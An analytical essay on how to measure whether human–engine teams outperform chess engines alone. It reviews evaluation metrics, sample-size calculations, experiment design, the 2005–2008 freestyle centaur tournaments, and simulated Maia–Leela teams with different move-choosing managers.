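A chess game has one result but dozens of moves, so experimenters often use a strong engine to evaluate each move. Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, an analysis of centaur tournaments, uses three measures. The first is the percentage of moves that match the engine's choice. The second is the average error, which is how much worse the engine rates the position after the move played than after its own choice. The third is the same average, with errors scaled down when one side is already ahead, because players make larger errors in lopsided positions.

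Engines express their evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A loss of 100 centipawns can turn a drawn position into a lost one, but it hardly matters to a player who is already a queen ahead. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) therefore converts evaluations to estimated chances of winning before comparing moves. It uses Lichess's thresholds, under which a move is a blunder if it lowers those chances by more than 30 percentage points and good if it lowers them by 10 or less. The right conversion depends on the players' skill. Regan found in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that players rated in the 2600s turn the same advantage into points more reliably than players rated in the 1600s.

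*AI-powered mechanisms as judges* (2022) points out another weakness of averages. A player in a dead-drawn position can make many easy, accurate moves and so lower their average error without playing any better. Adding up the errors avoids this, though longer games then tend to have larger totals. *Game Intelligence* (2023) describes a study that compared online and in-person chess, adjusting for the position, its complexity, the player's rating and the time left. The study also left out the first 15 moves, which top players often prepare at home. The same precaution matters for centaurs, who may have prepared with the same engine that later evaluates their moves.

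The choice of judging engine can bias the comparison in favour of teams that used a similar one. Regan first judged the centaur tournaments with the engine Rybka 3, but many of the teams had used earlier versions of Rybka, so their moves might have matched Rybka 3's because the versions evaluate positions similarly. When he repeated the analysis with Stockfish, which side came out ahead still depended on the measure. Regan also computes ratings from moves alone, and admits that the result "is really measuring similarity to RYBKA 3". These ratings also have a large uncertainty, such as 2850 plus or minus 190 for the computer Deep Blue in its 1997 match against Kasparov.

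An experimenter can reduce this bias by rating moves with an engine that no team consulted, preferably a stronger one, and checking the results with another engine. But no engine's rating will reward a slightly inferior move for setting the opponent a difficult problem. If a human helps the team by knowing what troubles other humans, measures of move quality may count that help as a mistake.

### How many games are enough?

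If a team scores 54% over 100 games, the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 64%, or from 40 Elo points weaker than its opponent to 98 points stronger, so the team could still be the weaker side.

To plan a test, an experimenter has to choose an acceptable rate of false alarms and a chance of detecting a real effect, known as the power. Common choices are 5% and 80%. If every game has a winner and the games are independent, the number needed to distinguish a true 54% from a known 50% is

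n ≈ (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.54 × 0.46))² / 0.04² ≈ 1,225

The 0.04 is the difference to be detected, and because the formula squares it, halving the difference quadruples the number of games.

That calculation treats the 50% as known exactly. But in a test of synergy, the experimenter usually has to measure the agent's score as well as the team's. Luck affects both measurements, so the team and the agent each need to play about twice as many games.

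| True score | Elo difference from 50% | Games against a known 50% | Games in each arm, if the other arm's true score is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 14 | about 4,900 | about 9,800 |
| 54% | 28 | about 1,225 | about 2,450 |
| 60% | 70 | about 195 | about 385 |
| 70% | 147 | about 47 | about 90 |

Having the team play directly against the agent alone takes fewer games. If the sides are balanced, a team no better than the agent should score 50%, so the agent's score doesn't have to be measured separately. The drawback is that the team can use its own copy of the agent to predict its opponent's replies and prepare for them, an advantage it wouldn't have against anyone else.

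Draws can reduce the number of games needed because they make scores vary less from game to game. If half of all games are drawn, detecting a score of 54% takes about 610 games instead of the 1,225 needed without draws. But if nearly all games are drawn, even a much better team can't score far above 50%. *Fairer Chess* mentions 10,000 games that AlphaZero played against itself, of which 98% were draws. At that rate, a player who won all the remaining games would score only 51%.

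Programs can easily play 1,225 games, but people would need about 300 hours at 15 minutes a game. A sequential test can reduce the number of games needed. After every game, the experimenter compares how well two hypotheses fit the results so far, for example that one engine is 50 Elo points stronger or 50 points weaker than the other, and stops when the evidence passes a limit chosen in advance. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every game and stopping at the first significant result would instead produce many false positives. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* used a sequential test with a maximum of 30 games per pair. That is enough to detect large gaps, but after 30 games with an even score, the standard error is still about 63 Elo points.

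Picking the best of many teams by their results is also risky. Flick and colleagues simulated ten chess openings whose true win rates varied with a standard deviation of three percentage points. With 290 games for each, the opening with the best results was truly the best in only 44% of the simulations, and finding the truly best one 80% of the time took about 5,000 games each. The same would hold for ten agents a person might team up with. In the real games, one opening move won 40.0% of the time while the other moves won 46.9%, a highly significant difference. When the researchers tested that move again in new games, the gap was 2.6 points and no longer significant. The new test was too small to rule out the original gap, but results picked for being extreme usually shrink when retested.

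### Assigning people to conditions

Gao and colleagues had 30 people play with each type of agent, without telling them which type they had. Comparing the same person's results under different conditions removes differences in skill between people, which can be much larger than the effect of a partner. But if everyone plays alone first and with the agent afterwards, any improvement from practice will be counted as a benefit of the team.

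Randomising whether people play alone or with the agent first balances the effects of ordinary practice, but it doesn't correct for what people learn from the agent. Suppose people win 58% of games with an agent, and alone they win 50% before playing with it and 54% afterwards. If half of them start alone and half start with the agent, their average win rate alone is 52%, so the estimated augmentation is 6 points instead of 8. An experimenter can check for this by analysing only the first condition each person played, although this leaves less data.

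Researchers can instead assign each game at random to one condition. Nobody has to play in every condition, and no position carries over, because each game starts afresh. A person who plays only one game can't carry over any learning either, but most people play several, and then the games are not independent. Suppose that 30 people play 20 games each and that the results of any two games by the same person have a correlation of 0.05. Those 600 games estimate the average win rate only as precisely as about 308 independent games would, since 600 / (1 + 19 × 0.05) ≈ 308. Gao and colleagues treated each game as a separate observation when they calculated confidence intervals for players' ratings of the agents, which makes the intervals too narrow if some people always give higher ratings than others. When everyone plays in both conditions, a simple remedy is to calculate the difference between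 conditions for each person and analyse those differences.

Randomising advice by turn, as Gu and colleagues did in Diplomacy, gives far more assignments per game, but the turns affect one another. A strong position reached with advice still helps on the next turn, when the player may have no advice, so the comparison credits some of the benefit of advice to turns without it. Advice can also look better than it is if it wins a centre now but makes an enemy who does harm later. When an advised player takes a centre from an unadvised one, the comparison counts the same centre twice, as a gain with advice and a loss without it.

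Economists and statisticians know this problem from switchback experiments, in which a company turns a new price or policy on and off for a whole market. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) gives the example of a taxi platform that tests two fares on 20,000 ride requests, choosing a fare at random for each block of 1,000, so it has 20,000 observations but only 20 independent assignments. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) shows how much carry-over from one period to the next can reduce the benefit of more data. Eight times as much data can cut the error to about a third when there is no carry-over, but at best halves it when there is carry-over and the analysis simply compares "on" and "off" periods.

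The usual remedy for carry-over is to ignore the periods just after a switch. Liu and Zhong keep only stretches with the same treatment throughout, drop the first few periods of each, and compare the rest. They also offer a test of how long the effects last. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) recommends planning for carry-over from the start. If effects last two hours, the experimenter should generally assign a new treatment every two hours.

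This is difficult in a game. With four advice settings and a new draw every turn, only one in 16 three-turn runs has the same setting throughout. Keeping each setting for more turns would help, but an alliance or a lost army may affect every remaining turn, in which case only whole games are independent of each other. Randomising by turn can still measure how much advice helps on one turn when the player has had advice on some earlier turns and not on others. It can't measure how much better someone would do with an adviser for the whole game.

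### Estimating what one member contributes

Researchers can estimate a team member's contribution by replacing that member and measuring the team again. Research on ad hoc teamwork, where an agent has to cooperate with partners it has never met, routinely uses this method. *RecBayes* (2025) follows a procedure that Stone and colleagues proposed in 2010, which measures a team of regular partners and then replaces one of them at random with the agent under test. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) puts the agent in each seat in turn and averages the results, so that the score doesn't depend on one favorable role. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) explains that the aim is to find out how well the agent does in whichever team it joins.

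A person's measured contribution to a team depends on who replaces them. Suppose a person and four agents win 54% of games against a fixed opponent. With the person replaced, the team wins 50% if the substitute is a fifth agent and 35% if it is a beginner. The person therefore adds 4 percentage points compared with an agent and 19 compared with a beginner. Only the comparison with the fifth agent is relevant to synergy, because it sets the mixed team against a team made up entirely of agents.

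Replacing one member at a time can produce estimates of individual contributions that don't add up to the team's total advantage. For example, a pair might win 60% of its games because one member sets up attacks that only the other can finish. If replacing either one lowers the win rate to 50%, each seems to contribute 10 points. But replacing both might also leave the team at 50%, in which case the pair's total advantage is 10 points rather than 20, and it comes from the combination of the two.

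### What players think of their partner

Players' opinions are a separate outcome from the team's results. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) reports an experiment with 119 participants in which teams scored significantly more with a new agent than with either of two comparison agents. However, participants rated the new agent significantly higher than only one of the two on how smoothly the team worked and how much they trusted the agent.

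The wording of the question also matters. Gao and colleagues found that people thought agents that followed commands at random responded more reasonably than agents that followed none. Yet people liked the random ones less overall and won fewer games with them. A player's rating right after a match may also partly reflect whether the team won. Satisfaction is worth measuring because it affects whether people will keep playing with an agent, but it can't replace a win rate.

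## Computer-assisted chess, from 1998 to today

The best-known claim for human–agent teams comes from chess. In 1998, a year after losing a match to the computer Deep Blue, Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which both players may consult an engine during the game. León, Spain, hosted such contests between some of the world's top players until 2002. In the first match, Kasparov drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. The engines may have cancelled out Kasparov's advantage in calculation, though with so few games the difference could also have been luck. Both sides in León were teams, so the matches can't show whether a team beats an engine playing alone.

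### Eight tournaments open to anyone

The freestyle tournaments that followed did set teams against unassisted engines. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight of them between 2005 and 2008, all on the internet server Playchess. Anyone could enter, alone or in a team. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) lists books, clubmates, grandmasters and computers among the permitted help. An entrant could also let an engine play every move.

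Most events had a main tournament of about eight rounds, and the leaders went on to a final. In *Freestyle tournament*, Nickel (2006) counted 146 entrants in the second event. Nearly 100 of them played as centaurs, 24 let an engine play the whole tournament, and 25 switched between the two. Each player had 45 minutes for the game plus 5 seconds per move. In the third event, this rose to 60 minutes plus 15 seconds per move.

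Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster, wrote many of the surviving reports. He played in the tournaments as a centaur, joined discussions about their rules, and thought centaurs were the better kind of entrant, so I give more weight to the results he recorded than to his explanations of them.

### What the people did

The first winner was ZackS, a team of two amateurs from New Hampshire, Zackary Stephen and Steven Cramton. Their US ratings were 1381 and 1685, far below master level, and they used three ordinary computers. In the final they beat a team led by the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov by 2.5 to 1.5, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005).

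In *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*, Stephen and Cramton (2005) say they prepared their openings. In the one game they won in the final, they played a line that Stephen had tried in hundreds of games on the server, and their sixteenth move, a pawn advance, came from a correspondence game he had found. Once out of their preparation, they usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, analysed different ones separately, and compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder and Fritz. They sometimes overruled both. At move 23 nearly every engine ranked a pawn move first, but they moved the queen because it would make Dobrov's only sensible plan harder to carry out.

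Dagh Nielsen, a Danish mathematician and club player, won the fifth event with no human teammates, running the engine Rybka on two computers. The faster computer looked for the best line, while the slower one listed two to four alternatives so he could see whether a move was forced or others deserved a look. Nielsen's account appears in Nickel's *Freestyle Chess* (2007). He thought it more useful to know one engine's blind spots well than to add a second engine.

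A game from the sixth event shows how a player could exploit such a blind spot. Mission Control, a copy of Rybka running on 32 processors with no human help, faced a centaur named Flyingfatman. At move 21, Flyingfatman played a fairly new move missing from Mission Control's store of opening moves. Three moves later, Flyingfatman made a quiet bishop move whose attack depended on sacrificing a rook for a knight six moves after that. Nickel (2007), in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, explains that Mission Control did not search far enough ahead to find the sacrifice in time. Flyingfatman had an engine too, but a person can play out a promising line on the analysis board and restart the engine from the final position, so that it searches further down that line.

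People also lost games for reasons that had little to do with chess. Nickel (2006), in *Rajlich Team won the third Freestyle tournament*, describes a finalist who ruined an equal position with a mouse slip, then did it again three rounds later. Another player lost on time in a blocked, drawish position. Crowther (2006) reported in *The Week in Chess 597* that Nickel himself had outplayed the chess machine Hydra in the second final before running short of time. Unassisted engines also had accidents, mostly crashes and lost connections.

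### Did a human–engine team always come first?

Accounts of freestyle chess often state that human–engine teams always won. The results of the first seven events mostly agree, with one important exception.

| Event | Winner | Who or what was playing | Draws in the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (June 2005) | ZackS | Two amateurs with several engines | 3 of 4 |
| 2 (April 2006) | Zor_champ | Hydra on 64 processors; human role unclear | 15 of 28 |
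| 3 (July 2006) | Rajlich | Rybka's programmer, a grandmaster and an international master, with Rybka | 20 of 28 |
| 4 (October 2006) | Xakru | Two strong Czech players with several engines | 27 of 45 |
| 5 (March 2007) | Flying Saucers | Dagh Nielsen with Rybka | 30 of 45 |
| 6 (June 2007) | Rajlich | Rybka's programmer and his wife, an international master, with Rybka | 28 of 45 |
| 7 (2007) | Anson Williams | An experienced centaur player | – |

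In the eighth event, held in 2008, no previous champion even reached the final, as ChessBase reported.

The second event is the exception. Before its final, Nickel reported that four of the eight finalists were pure engines. He identified four finalists other than Zor_champ as centaurs, so Zor_champ must have been one of the engines. Six months later, in *Fall of Favourites at 4th PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, Nickel passed on rumours that Zor_champ's operator had played as a centaur, using Hydra along with other engines. The operator kept the method secret. I count this event as a probable win for an engine, and certainly not as evidence for centaurs.

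Other engines besides Zor_champ also did well there. If all eight finalists played the final the way they had qualified, the four engines scored 10 out of 16 points against the four centaurs, according to the table Crowther published. Excluding Zor_champ, the engines scored 7 out of 12.

Unassisted engines also finished first in the main tournaments of the second, fourth and sixth events. The most surprising was Vvarkey, a copy of Rybka on a single ordinary PC, which scored 7.5 out of 8. All three did worse in the finals, where Vvarkey scored 3 out of 7, Nebula shared third place, and Mission Control came sixth. Nickel thinks this happened because finalists knew whom they would face and could prepare traps for a particular engine. That probably played a part, as it did in the Mission Control game. But finishing first after only eight games also takes some luck, so the engines were likely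 to do somewhat worse in the finals anyway.

The list of winners is also weak evidence that centaurs had an advantage, because they may have won often just by being numerous. About 68% of the entrants in the second event were centaurs. If the winner of each event had been drawn by lot from such a field, centaurs would have won at least six of seven events about 29% of the time. The fourth event provides better evidence. *The Freestyle Champion is Xakru, dammit!* (Nickel, 2006) includes Nielsen's estimate that pure engines made up 30% to 50% of the preliminary field, but they took only two of the ten places in the final. In the second event, however, engines that played the whole way through made up 16% of the field and took half the places.

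### Kasparov's claim

In a 2010 essay, Kasparov concluded from ZackS's victory that a weak human with a machine and a "better process" was superior to a strong computer alone, and even to a strong human with a machine and a worse process. Writers have repeated the idea since, often in a broader form. In the 2019 essay *Can Chess Survive Artificial Intelligence?*, Wilkenfeld wrote that human–computer teams are better than any computer playing alone, but gave no results to support this.

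ZackS finished far ahead of a strong computer. In the main tournament of the first event, they scored 6.5 out of 8, while a 16-processor Hydra without human help scored 3.5 and came 24th. A 32-processor Hydra with human help scored 4 and came 16th. The two Hydra entries are the closest comparison in the record of the same agent with and without a person, but they finished half a point apart and used different hardware. The larger machine was also running a version installed two days earlier that its team had not fully tested.

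ZackS's later results were good but not exceptional. They ranked 33rd on a rating list compiled after the sixth event, with a score of 57.7% over 65 games. Vvarkey, the unassisted Rybka, topped the same list at 2754, just ahead of Rajlich's team at 2740. That lead doesn't show that the engine was better, because Vvarkey's rating is based on 15 games and, by my calculation, has a 95% interval of roughly 2620 to 2950.

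The part of the claim about process is harder to test because nobody measured the quality of a team's process separately from its results. Once ZackS had won, it was easy to say they had the better process. They were also weak only as chess players. Stephen had run more than 10,000 engine games on the server before the tournament, which probably taught him more about the engines than most grandmasters knew.

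Some evidence suggests that this kind of knowledge can replace skill at the board. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite work by Krakowski and colleagues that compared conventional, centaur and engine tournaments. It found that once strong engines help choose the moves, a person's ability at ordinary chess predicts results less well, and skill at selecting and configuring engines starts to matter. In the second freestyle event, only two of about thirty titled players reached the final. But three of the four semi-finalists in the first event were grandmasters' teams, and Rajlich's team, which won twice, had titled players both times. The record supports the claim that a weak chess player can be a strong centaur player, but it doesn't show that process generally matters more than strength.

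The tournaments also lacked a proper engine-only arm. Entrants chose how to play and could switch partway through. Nickel mentions people who took over from an engine because they were dissatisfied with it, so the engines that played to the end were disproportionately those that had been winning. Tired centaurs who handed their games to an engine would bias the comparison the other way. Hardware ranged from one old PC to 64 processors, and Nielsen won the fifth final partly on a computer that Rajlich had lent him.

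After four engines reached the second final, the organisers also lengthened the games to give the humans on each team more time for analysis. This was reasonable for a contest meant to showcase centaurs, but it means that the later results come from conditions chosen partly to help them.

### Regan's comparison of the moves

In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Regan used the engine Stockfish 4 to examine 850 performances from the eight freestyle tournaments and 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. Each performance contained at least 100 moves. He then ranked all the performances together. If the two groups were equally good, freestyle players should have filled about half of the top places.

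When Regan ranked players by how often they chose Stockfish's preferred move, freestyle players took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. They kept this lead when he added games played by computers over the following five years, although engines had improved by then. But when he ranked players by average error, freestyle players took slightly less than half of the top places, whether or not he scaled the errors to allow for lopsided positions.

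The two measures can rank players differently because agreement counts every departure from Stockfish's choice equally, no matter how many centipawns it loses. In an invented example, suppose a centaur departs from Stockfish's choice on 30 of 100 moves and loses 20 centipawns each time, while an engine departs on 40 and loses 10 each time. The centaur agrees with Stockfish more often, but its average error is 6 centipawns per move and the engine's is 4.

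The way centaurs chose moves may also have raised their agreement with the judging engine. ZackS often took candidate moves from the consensus of several engines, and a move that several engines rank highly is more likely to be another engine's choice. That would give centaurs higher agreement even if the consensus move was no better than the alternative. Judging the moves with Stockfish 4, which no team could have consulted, doesn't remove this effect.

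Regan attributes the computers' low average error to one set of games, the long matches run by a testing group called CEGT. Those engines had two hours for their first 40 moves, whereas freestyle players had between 45 and 90 minutes plus a few seconds per move. The extra time alone may explain the smaller errors, and centaurs might have led on both measures against engines with the same time. Regan's rankings also describe the best performances, and a group can dominate the top 100 without being better on average. I think his study is fairly good evidence that the best centaurs chose moves differently from engines of their day, but weak evidence that they chose better moves.

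### Stronger engines and more draws

Engines have become much stronger since the last of these tournaments. In a 1,000-game match that Wilkenfeld describes, AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 155 wins and 6 losses, and today's engines are stronger still. A person who could find mistakes in Rybka's play in 2007 would find far fewer in a modern engine's. Ciancarini and Pareschi suggest that people's useful contribution has shifted from choosing moves to choosing and managing the engines. Few researchers have tested this. Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped 84 chess studies from 2023 to 2026, and only seven evaluated synergy between humans and AI.

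Correspondence chess should give a person the best chance to contribute, because players have days to think about a move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation, which runs the world championship, does not forbid engines, though Regan notes that even finalists have considered using them a grey area. In recent finals almost every game has ended in a draw, and one or two wins can decide the title.

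Draws were already common in freestyle chess. In the main tournament of the second event, where the field was very mixed, 37% of games were draws. The share rose to 54% in that event's final and was between 60% and 71% in the next four finals. (Nickel gave 75% for the third final, but his results table shows 20 draws in 28 games, or 71%.) In the fifth final, the bottom two finishers had ten of the fifteen losses, and only five games among the other eight teams had a winner.

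A contest in which every entrant is a human–engine team can't measure what the human contributes, whatever its draw rate. The draws in correspondence chess could mean that the human adds nothing, since everyone plays the engine's moves and the engines are equally good. They could also occur if every finalist added a great deal. If each person made their team 50 Elo points stronger than its engine, their opponents would gain 50 points too, and the games would be as even as before.

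Another possibility is that too many chess games end in draws for an advantage to show. Good defence seems to be enough to draw most positions, and AlphaZero drew 98% of its games against itself, so a high draw rate is normal between two very strong and equal players. However, a high draw rate doesn't hide every difference. AlphaZero and Stockfish drew 84% of their 1,000 games, yet AlphaZero's score of about 57% put it roughly 50 Elo points ahead. If people added that much to a modern engine, a match of similar length between the team and the engine alone would probably show it, as long as the draw rate was no higher.

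A championship final is much too short to measure a small difference in strength. If a player wins one game and draws 15, the results imply a lead of 22 Elo points over the field, but that lead depends entirely on one game. A single win need not reflect better analysis, since mouse slips have decided games in freestyle chess.

If people now help mainly by preventing an engine's rare losses, measuring their contribution would take even more games. Suppose the engine alone loses 1% of its games against a fixed opponent and the team loses 0.5%. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 4,700 games in each arm, which no one could play at correspondence speed. Starting from positions where one side is already under pressure would help, because fewer games would end in draws.

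## Choosing between the human's move and the machine's

When a centaur player and an engine select different moves, someone has to choose between them, and nobody can know how the game would have gone with the other move. Shoresh and Loewenstein avoided this problem by building their teams entirely from programs. A version of Maia that imitates players rated 1900 took the human's place, and Leela was its partner. When the two selected different moves, a manager chose between them. The opponent was always Stockfish.

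Their condition for synergy compares averages over opening positions:

average of R_team(s) > max[average of R_Maia(s), average of R_Leela(s)]

Here s is an opening position, and R(s) is the expected draw-adjusted score of the team, or of one partner alone, playing from s to the end of the game. The condition holds exactly when the synergy formula is positive. To estimate the averages, Shoresh and Loewenstein picked 500 opening positions at random and used each one twice, once as White and once as Black, for a total of 1,000 games.

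### Four managers

The simplest manager tosses a coin.

The expert manager is a strong version of Stockfish. It evaluates the position after Maia's move and after Leela's, and picks the move with the higher evaluation. It can't substitute a third move, even when both are poor. Shoresh and Loewenstein tried it at search depths of 1, 3, 5 and 15.

The trained manager is a neural network that takes the position as input and picks a partner. It isn't given either partner's move, so it has to learn which partner does better in which kind of position. It learns by reinforcement learning from the outcomes of games. Shoresh and Loewenstein had the team play a set of games under the current manager and recorded every position where the partners disagreed. From each position, they played the game out separately after Maia's move and after Leela's, with the current manager settling any later disagreements.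 They trained the next version of the manager on the results and repeated the process.

A perfect manager would also account for every later disagreement by working out what Maia, Leela and Stockfish would each do. That takes too much computing, so Shoresh and Loewenstein built an approximate oracle. At each disagreement, it plays out one game from each move, with the better partner making all the team's remaining moves and the actual opponent replying. It then picks the move that led to the better result.

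### Results for near-equal partners

In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong, and the opponent was an older Stockfish with a search depth of 1.

| Who made or chose the moves | Score | Gain over Maia alone |
|---|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 | – |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 | – |
| Team, coin toss | between the two | none |
| Team, expert manager at depth 1 | 0.4775 | 0.078 |
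| Team, expert manager at its best depth | 0.501 | 0.102 |
| Team, trained manager | 0.5435 | 0.144 |
| Team, approximate oracle | 0.799 | 0.400 |

Choosing between the partners' moves at random gained nothing, so the improvement came from choosing well. Against this opponent, the team with the trained manager was about 100 Elo points stronger than Maia alone. If the oracle's gain is taken as the pair's potential, the best expert achieved about a quarter of it and the trained manager a little over a third.

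Shoresh and Loewenstein take these results as a first sign that a manager needs to know its partners more than it needs to be good at chess, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. They report a Z-value of 2.95 for the trained manager's lead over the expert. (Z is a difference divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 are unlikely to be luck.) That figure matches a comparison with the depth-1 expert if every game is counted as a win or a loss. The same calculation against the best expert gives about 1.9, just short of the usual threshold, though allowing for draws would raise it somewhat. The trained manager had also learned from many games these two partners played against this opponent, while the expert had no information about the partners or the opponent.

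### Why the best move can be the wrong choice

Searching more deeply barely improved the expert's choices. Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to the "curse of knowledge," in which the expert evaluates each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, even though Maia and Leela supply the moves that follow.

A small game tree with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a team can either sacrifice a piece or make a quiet move. After the sacrifice, one follow-up wins and all others lose. After the quiet move, the best follow-up gives an expected score of 0.8, and other sensible moves give 0.7. The strong partner always finds the best follow-up. The weak partner finds it 30% of the time after the sacrifice and 50% after the quiet move.

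| First move | Strong partner plays next | Weak partner plays next | Coin toss decides who plays next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Quiet move | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.775 |

An engine that assumes perfect play values the sacrifice at 1.00 and the quiet move at 0.80, so it picks the sacrifice, but the coin-toss team does better with the quiet move. If the weak partner plays next with probability q, the sacrifice is worth 1 − 0.7q and the quiet move 0.8 − 0.05q. The sacrifice is therefore better only if q is below about 0.31.

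The Maia–Leela team's manager also chooses the next move, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The expert would recognise the winning follow-up if either partner recommended it. But if Maia recommends it 30% of the time and Leela 40%, independently, at least one of them does so only 58% of the time. The sacrifice is then worth 0.58, while the quiet move is worth at least 0.7. A deeper search helps the expert find more such wins, including ones its team can't carry out.

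Hamade and colleagues tested the coin-toss version in games between programs. Each side paired a strong program with a Maia that imitates players rated 1100. One of their agents looked two half-moves ahead (one turn for each side), averaged over who might be making those moves, and chose the move with the best average chance of winning. It scored 14% against Leela in ordinary chess, but its team scored 66.5% against Leela's team. That advantage came partly from making its partner's next move easier and partly from setting traps for the opposing Maia. A team facing a single strong opponent would have no weak player to trap.

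Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, applied the same idea to advice. They trained a clone on 256 million positions from Lichess to predict what a player of a given rating would do in a position and how well that player would score from there. Then, for each of 500,000 positions from people's games, they compared advising Stockfish's best move with advising the move after which the clone predicted the highest score for someone of the player's rating.

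When clones played out the rest of each game, the second kind of advice won more often at every rating. Its lead over Stockfish's advice was more than 2 percentage points for players rated 800 but only about 0.3 for players rated 2400, who can follow up more of the engine's moves. The same clone picked the advice and played out the games, which gives the method an advantage it wouldn't have with real people.

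The adviser could also step in repeatedly during a game. Stockfish's moves then became better than the clone-based advice once the adviser made about half of the moves for players rated 800, or about 5% for players rated 2400. The game tree predicts such a crossover, because a sharp move is safer when a strong player will probably make the next one.

### What the trained manager learned

Shoresh and Loewenstein examined which squares the trained manager's network weighted most heavily. It gave more weight to occupied squares than to empty ones, and to attacked pieces than to safe ones, although nobody had taught it how the pieces move. But it gave the squares involved in Maia's and Leela's moves no more weight than those in random legal moves. The manager had apparently learned something about chess without learning to predict their moves. This evidence is only suggestive, because these weights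 are a rough guide to what a network uses.

They also compared the positions where the manager preferred Maia with those where it preferred Leela, using 15 features that a chess player would understand. The team was ahead by an average of 5.5 points of material, slightly more than a rook, when the manager preferred Maia, and by 1 point when it preferred Leela. The positions where it preferred Maia also came later in the game. But the two groups overlapped heavily on every feature.

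A network trained to copy the manager from only these 15 features still scored 0.47, well above Maia alone. A simple weighted sum of the features, trained on game results, chose the same partner every time. In 1982, Kopec and Bratko found that machines were better at tactical problems and people at positional ones, especially those about pawn structure. A human manager could have used that as a rule, but Shoresh and Loewenstein found no comparably simple rule for Maia and Leela.

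The trained manager succeeded with little chess knowledge, which partly fits Krakowski and colleagues' finding that skill at working with engines in freestyle chess was unrelated, or even negatively related, to ordinary chess skill. However, the trained manager seemed to rely on some understanding of the board. Shoresh and Loewenstein infer that a centaur player who knew no chess at all would probably fail.

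### Unequal partners

In the next experiments, Shoresh and Loewenstein kept Maia the same but strengthened Leela in three steps. They also strengthened the opponent, Stockfish, by setting its search depth to 4, 7 and 10, so that Leela alone always scored about 0.5.

At the first step, the team with the expert manager and the team with the trained manager both beat Leela alone, and the expert's team did better. At the second and third steps, neither manager produced any synergy. The oracle's team beat Leela by a considerable margin at all three steps.

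The gain at the first step was small. For the trained manager, Z was 2.18, which luck alone would produce about 3% of the time. There were six such comparisons (two managers at three steps), which raises the chance that at least one would look this strong by luck. The expert's larger gain makes it more likely that the synergy at this step was real.

A manager's job gets harder as the partners become less equal, because the weaker one is right less often. In an invented example, a manager picks Maia's move in 80% of the disagreements where it is better and in 10% of the others. If Maia has the better move in 40 of 100 disagreements, the manager picks Maia correctly 32 times and wrongly 6 times. If Maia has the better move in only 5, the manager picks Maia correctly 4 times and wrongly 9 or 10 times. The manager's error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second, most of its decisions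 to overrule Leela are mistakes.

The oracle chose the weaker partner sparingly, and Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that Maia helps through a few decisions that have a large effect. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, found a similar concentration in games between two equally weakened copies of Stockfish. One well-timed move from a far stronger engine raised the average score from about 0.51 to 0.71, while one at a random moment added almost nothing. The helper in Keren's games was much the stronger player, though, whereas Maia has to find the few moments when it can improve on a partner that is usually right.

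The opponent may also explain part of the decline. Because Stockfish became stronger along with Leela, it would have punished Maia's mistakes more heavily at each step. Keeping Stockfish's strength fixed would separate the two effects, but a much stronger Leela would then win nearly every game, leaving little room for improvement.

### How much of the oracle's score could a real manager reach?

The oracle can run the opponent's program, which no manager could do in a real contest. This is an enormous advantage if Stockfish always gives the same reply in the same position, because once a simulated game ends in a win, the oracle can choose the same moves in the real game. Each time the human and the machine disagree on a move, the oracle has another chance to find a winning line.

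That could produce a high score even if combining the partners added little. For example, if three independent continuations each had a 40% chance of winning, at least one would win 78% of the time. This is close to the oracle's 0.799, and all three continuations could come from Maia. Running the same oracle on two of Maia's top-ranked moves would show how much of the score depends on having Leela in the team.

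Shoresh and Loewenstein describe the oracle's score as a lower bound on the best result the pair could achieve. That is correct for a manager with access to the opponent's program. For a manager without it, the best result could be much lower, so the gap between 0.5435 and 0.799 doesn't measure how much a practical manager could improve. The oracle does show that at least one partner often had a winning move, provided someone could identify it.

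### From the simulation to a real team

Maia differs from a real person in ways that matter here. Shoresh and Loewenstein used 10,000 disagreements between Maia and Leela to check whether Maia kept its human habits when playing in a team. Maia captured, gave check and castled more often than Leela, as they expected from descriptions of human bias. People also tend to avoid moving pieces backwards, but Maia avoided this no more than Leela did. *Otter* (2026) points out that even the later Maia-2 treats each position independently, whereas people blunder more when short of time and think differently after a mistake.

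Maia also never reacts to Leela. A centaur player can look at the engine's line and change their mind, or use the engine to check the move they were considering. That could make a real team stronger than the simulated one, or weaker if the person gives up good ideas too easily.

The training method would be difficult to use with a person because it requires playing out thousands of disagreements twice. A clone of that person could take their place, but results from Hamade and colleagues suggest that this would lose some of the benefit. They paired their best coin-toss agent with clones of 23 individual players, while the agent planned using a general Maia of similar rating. Its median score against Leela's team was 53.3%, compared with 66.5% when its model of the partner was exact. Part of the drop may be because the clones were stronger than the original Maia and so perhaps needed less help.

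Even when a team shows synergy, it may not be the best entry available. At depth 15, the expert manager would have scored 0.942 against the same opponent by playing its own moves, but it scored at most 0.501 by choosing between Maia's and Leela's. Anyone who has such an engine would do better to let it play. The trained manager can't play chess by itself, but its team was still far weaker than that engine. The study shows that two weak players with different habits can combine into a stronger one, but leaves open whether a person can add anything to the strongest engine.

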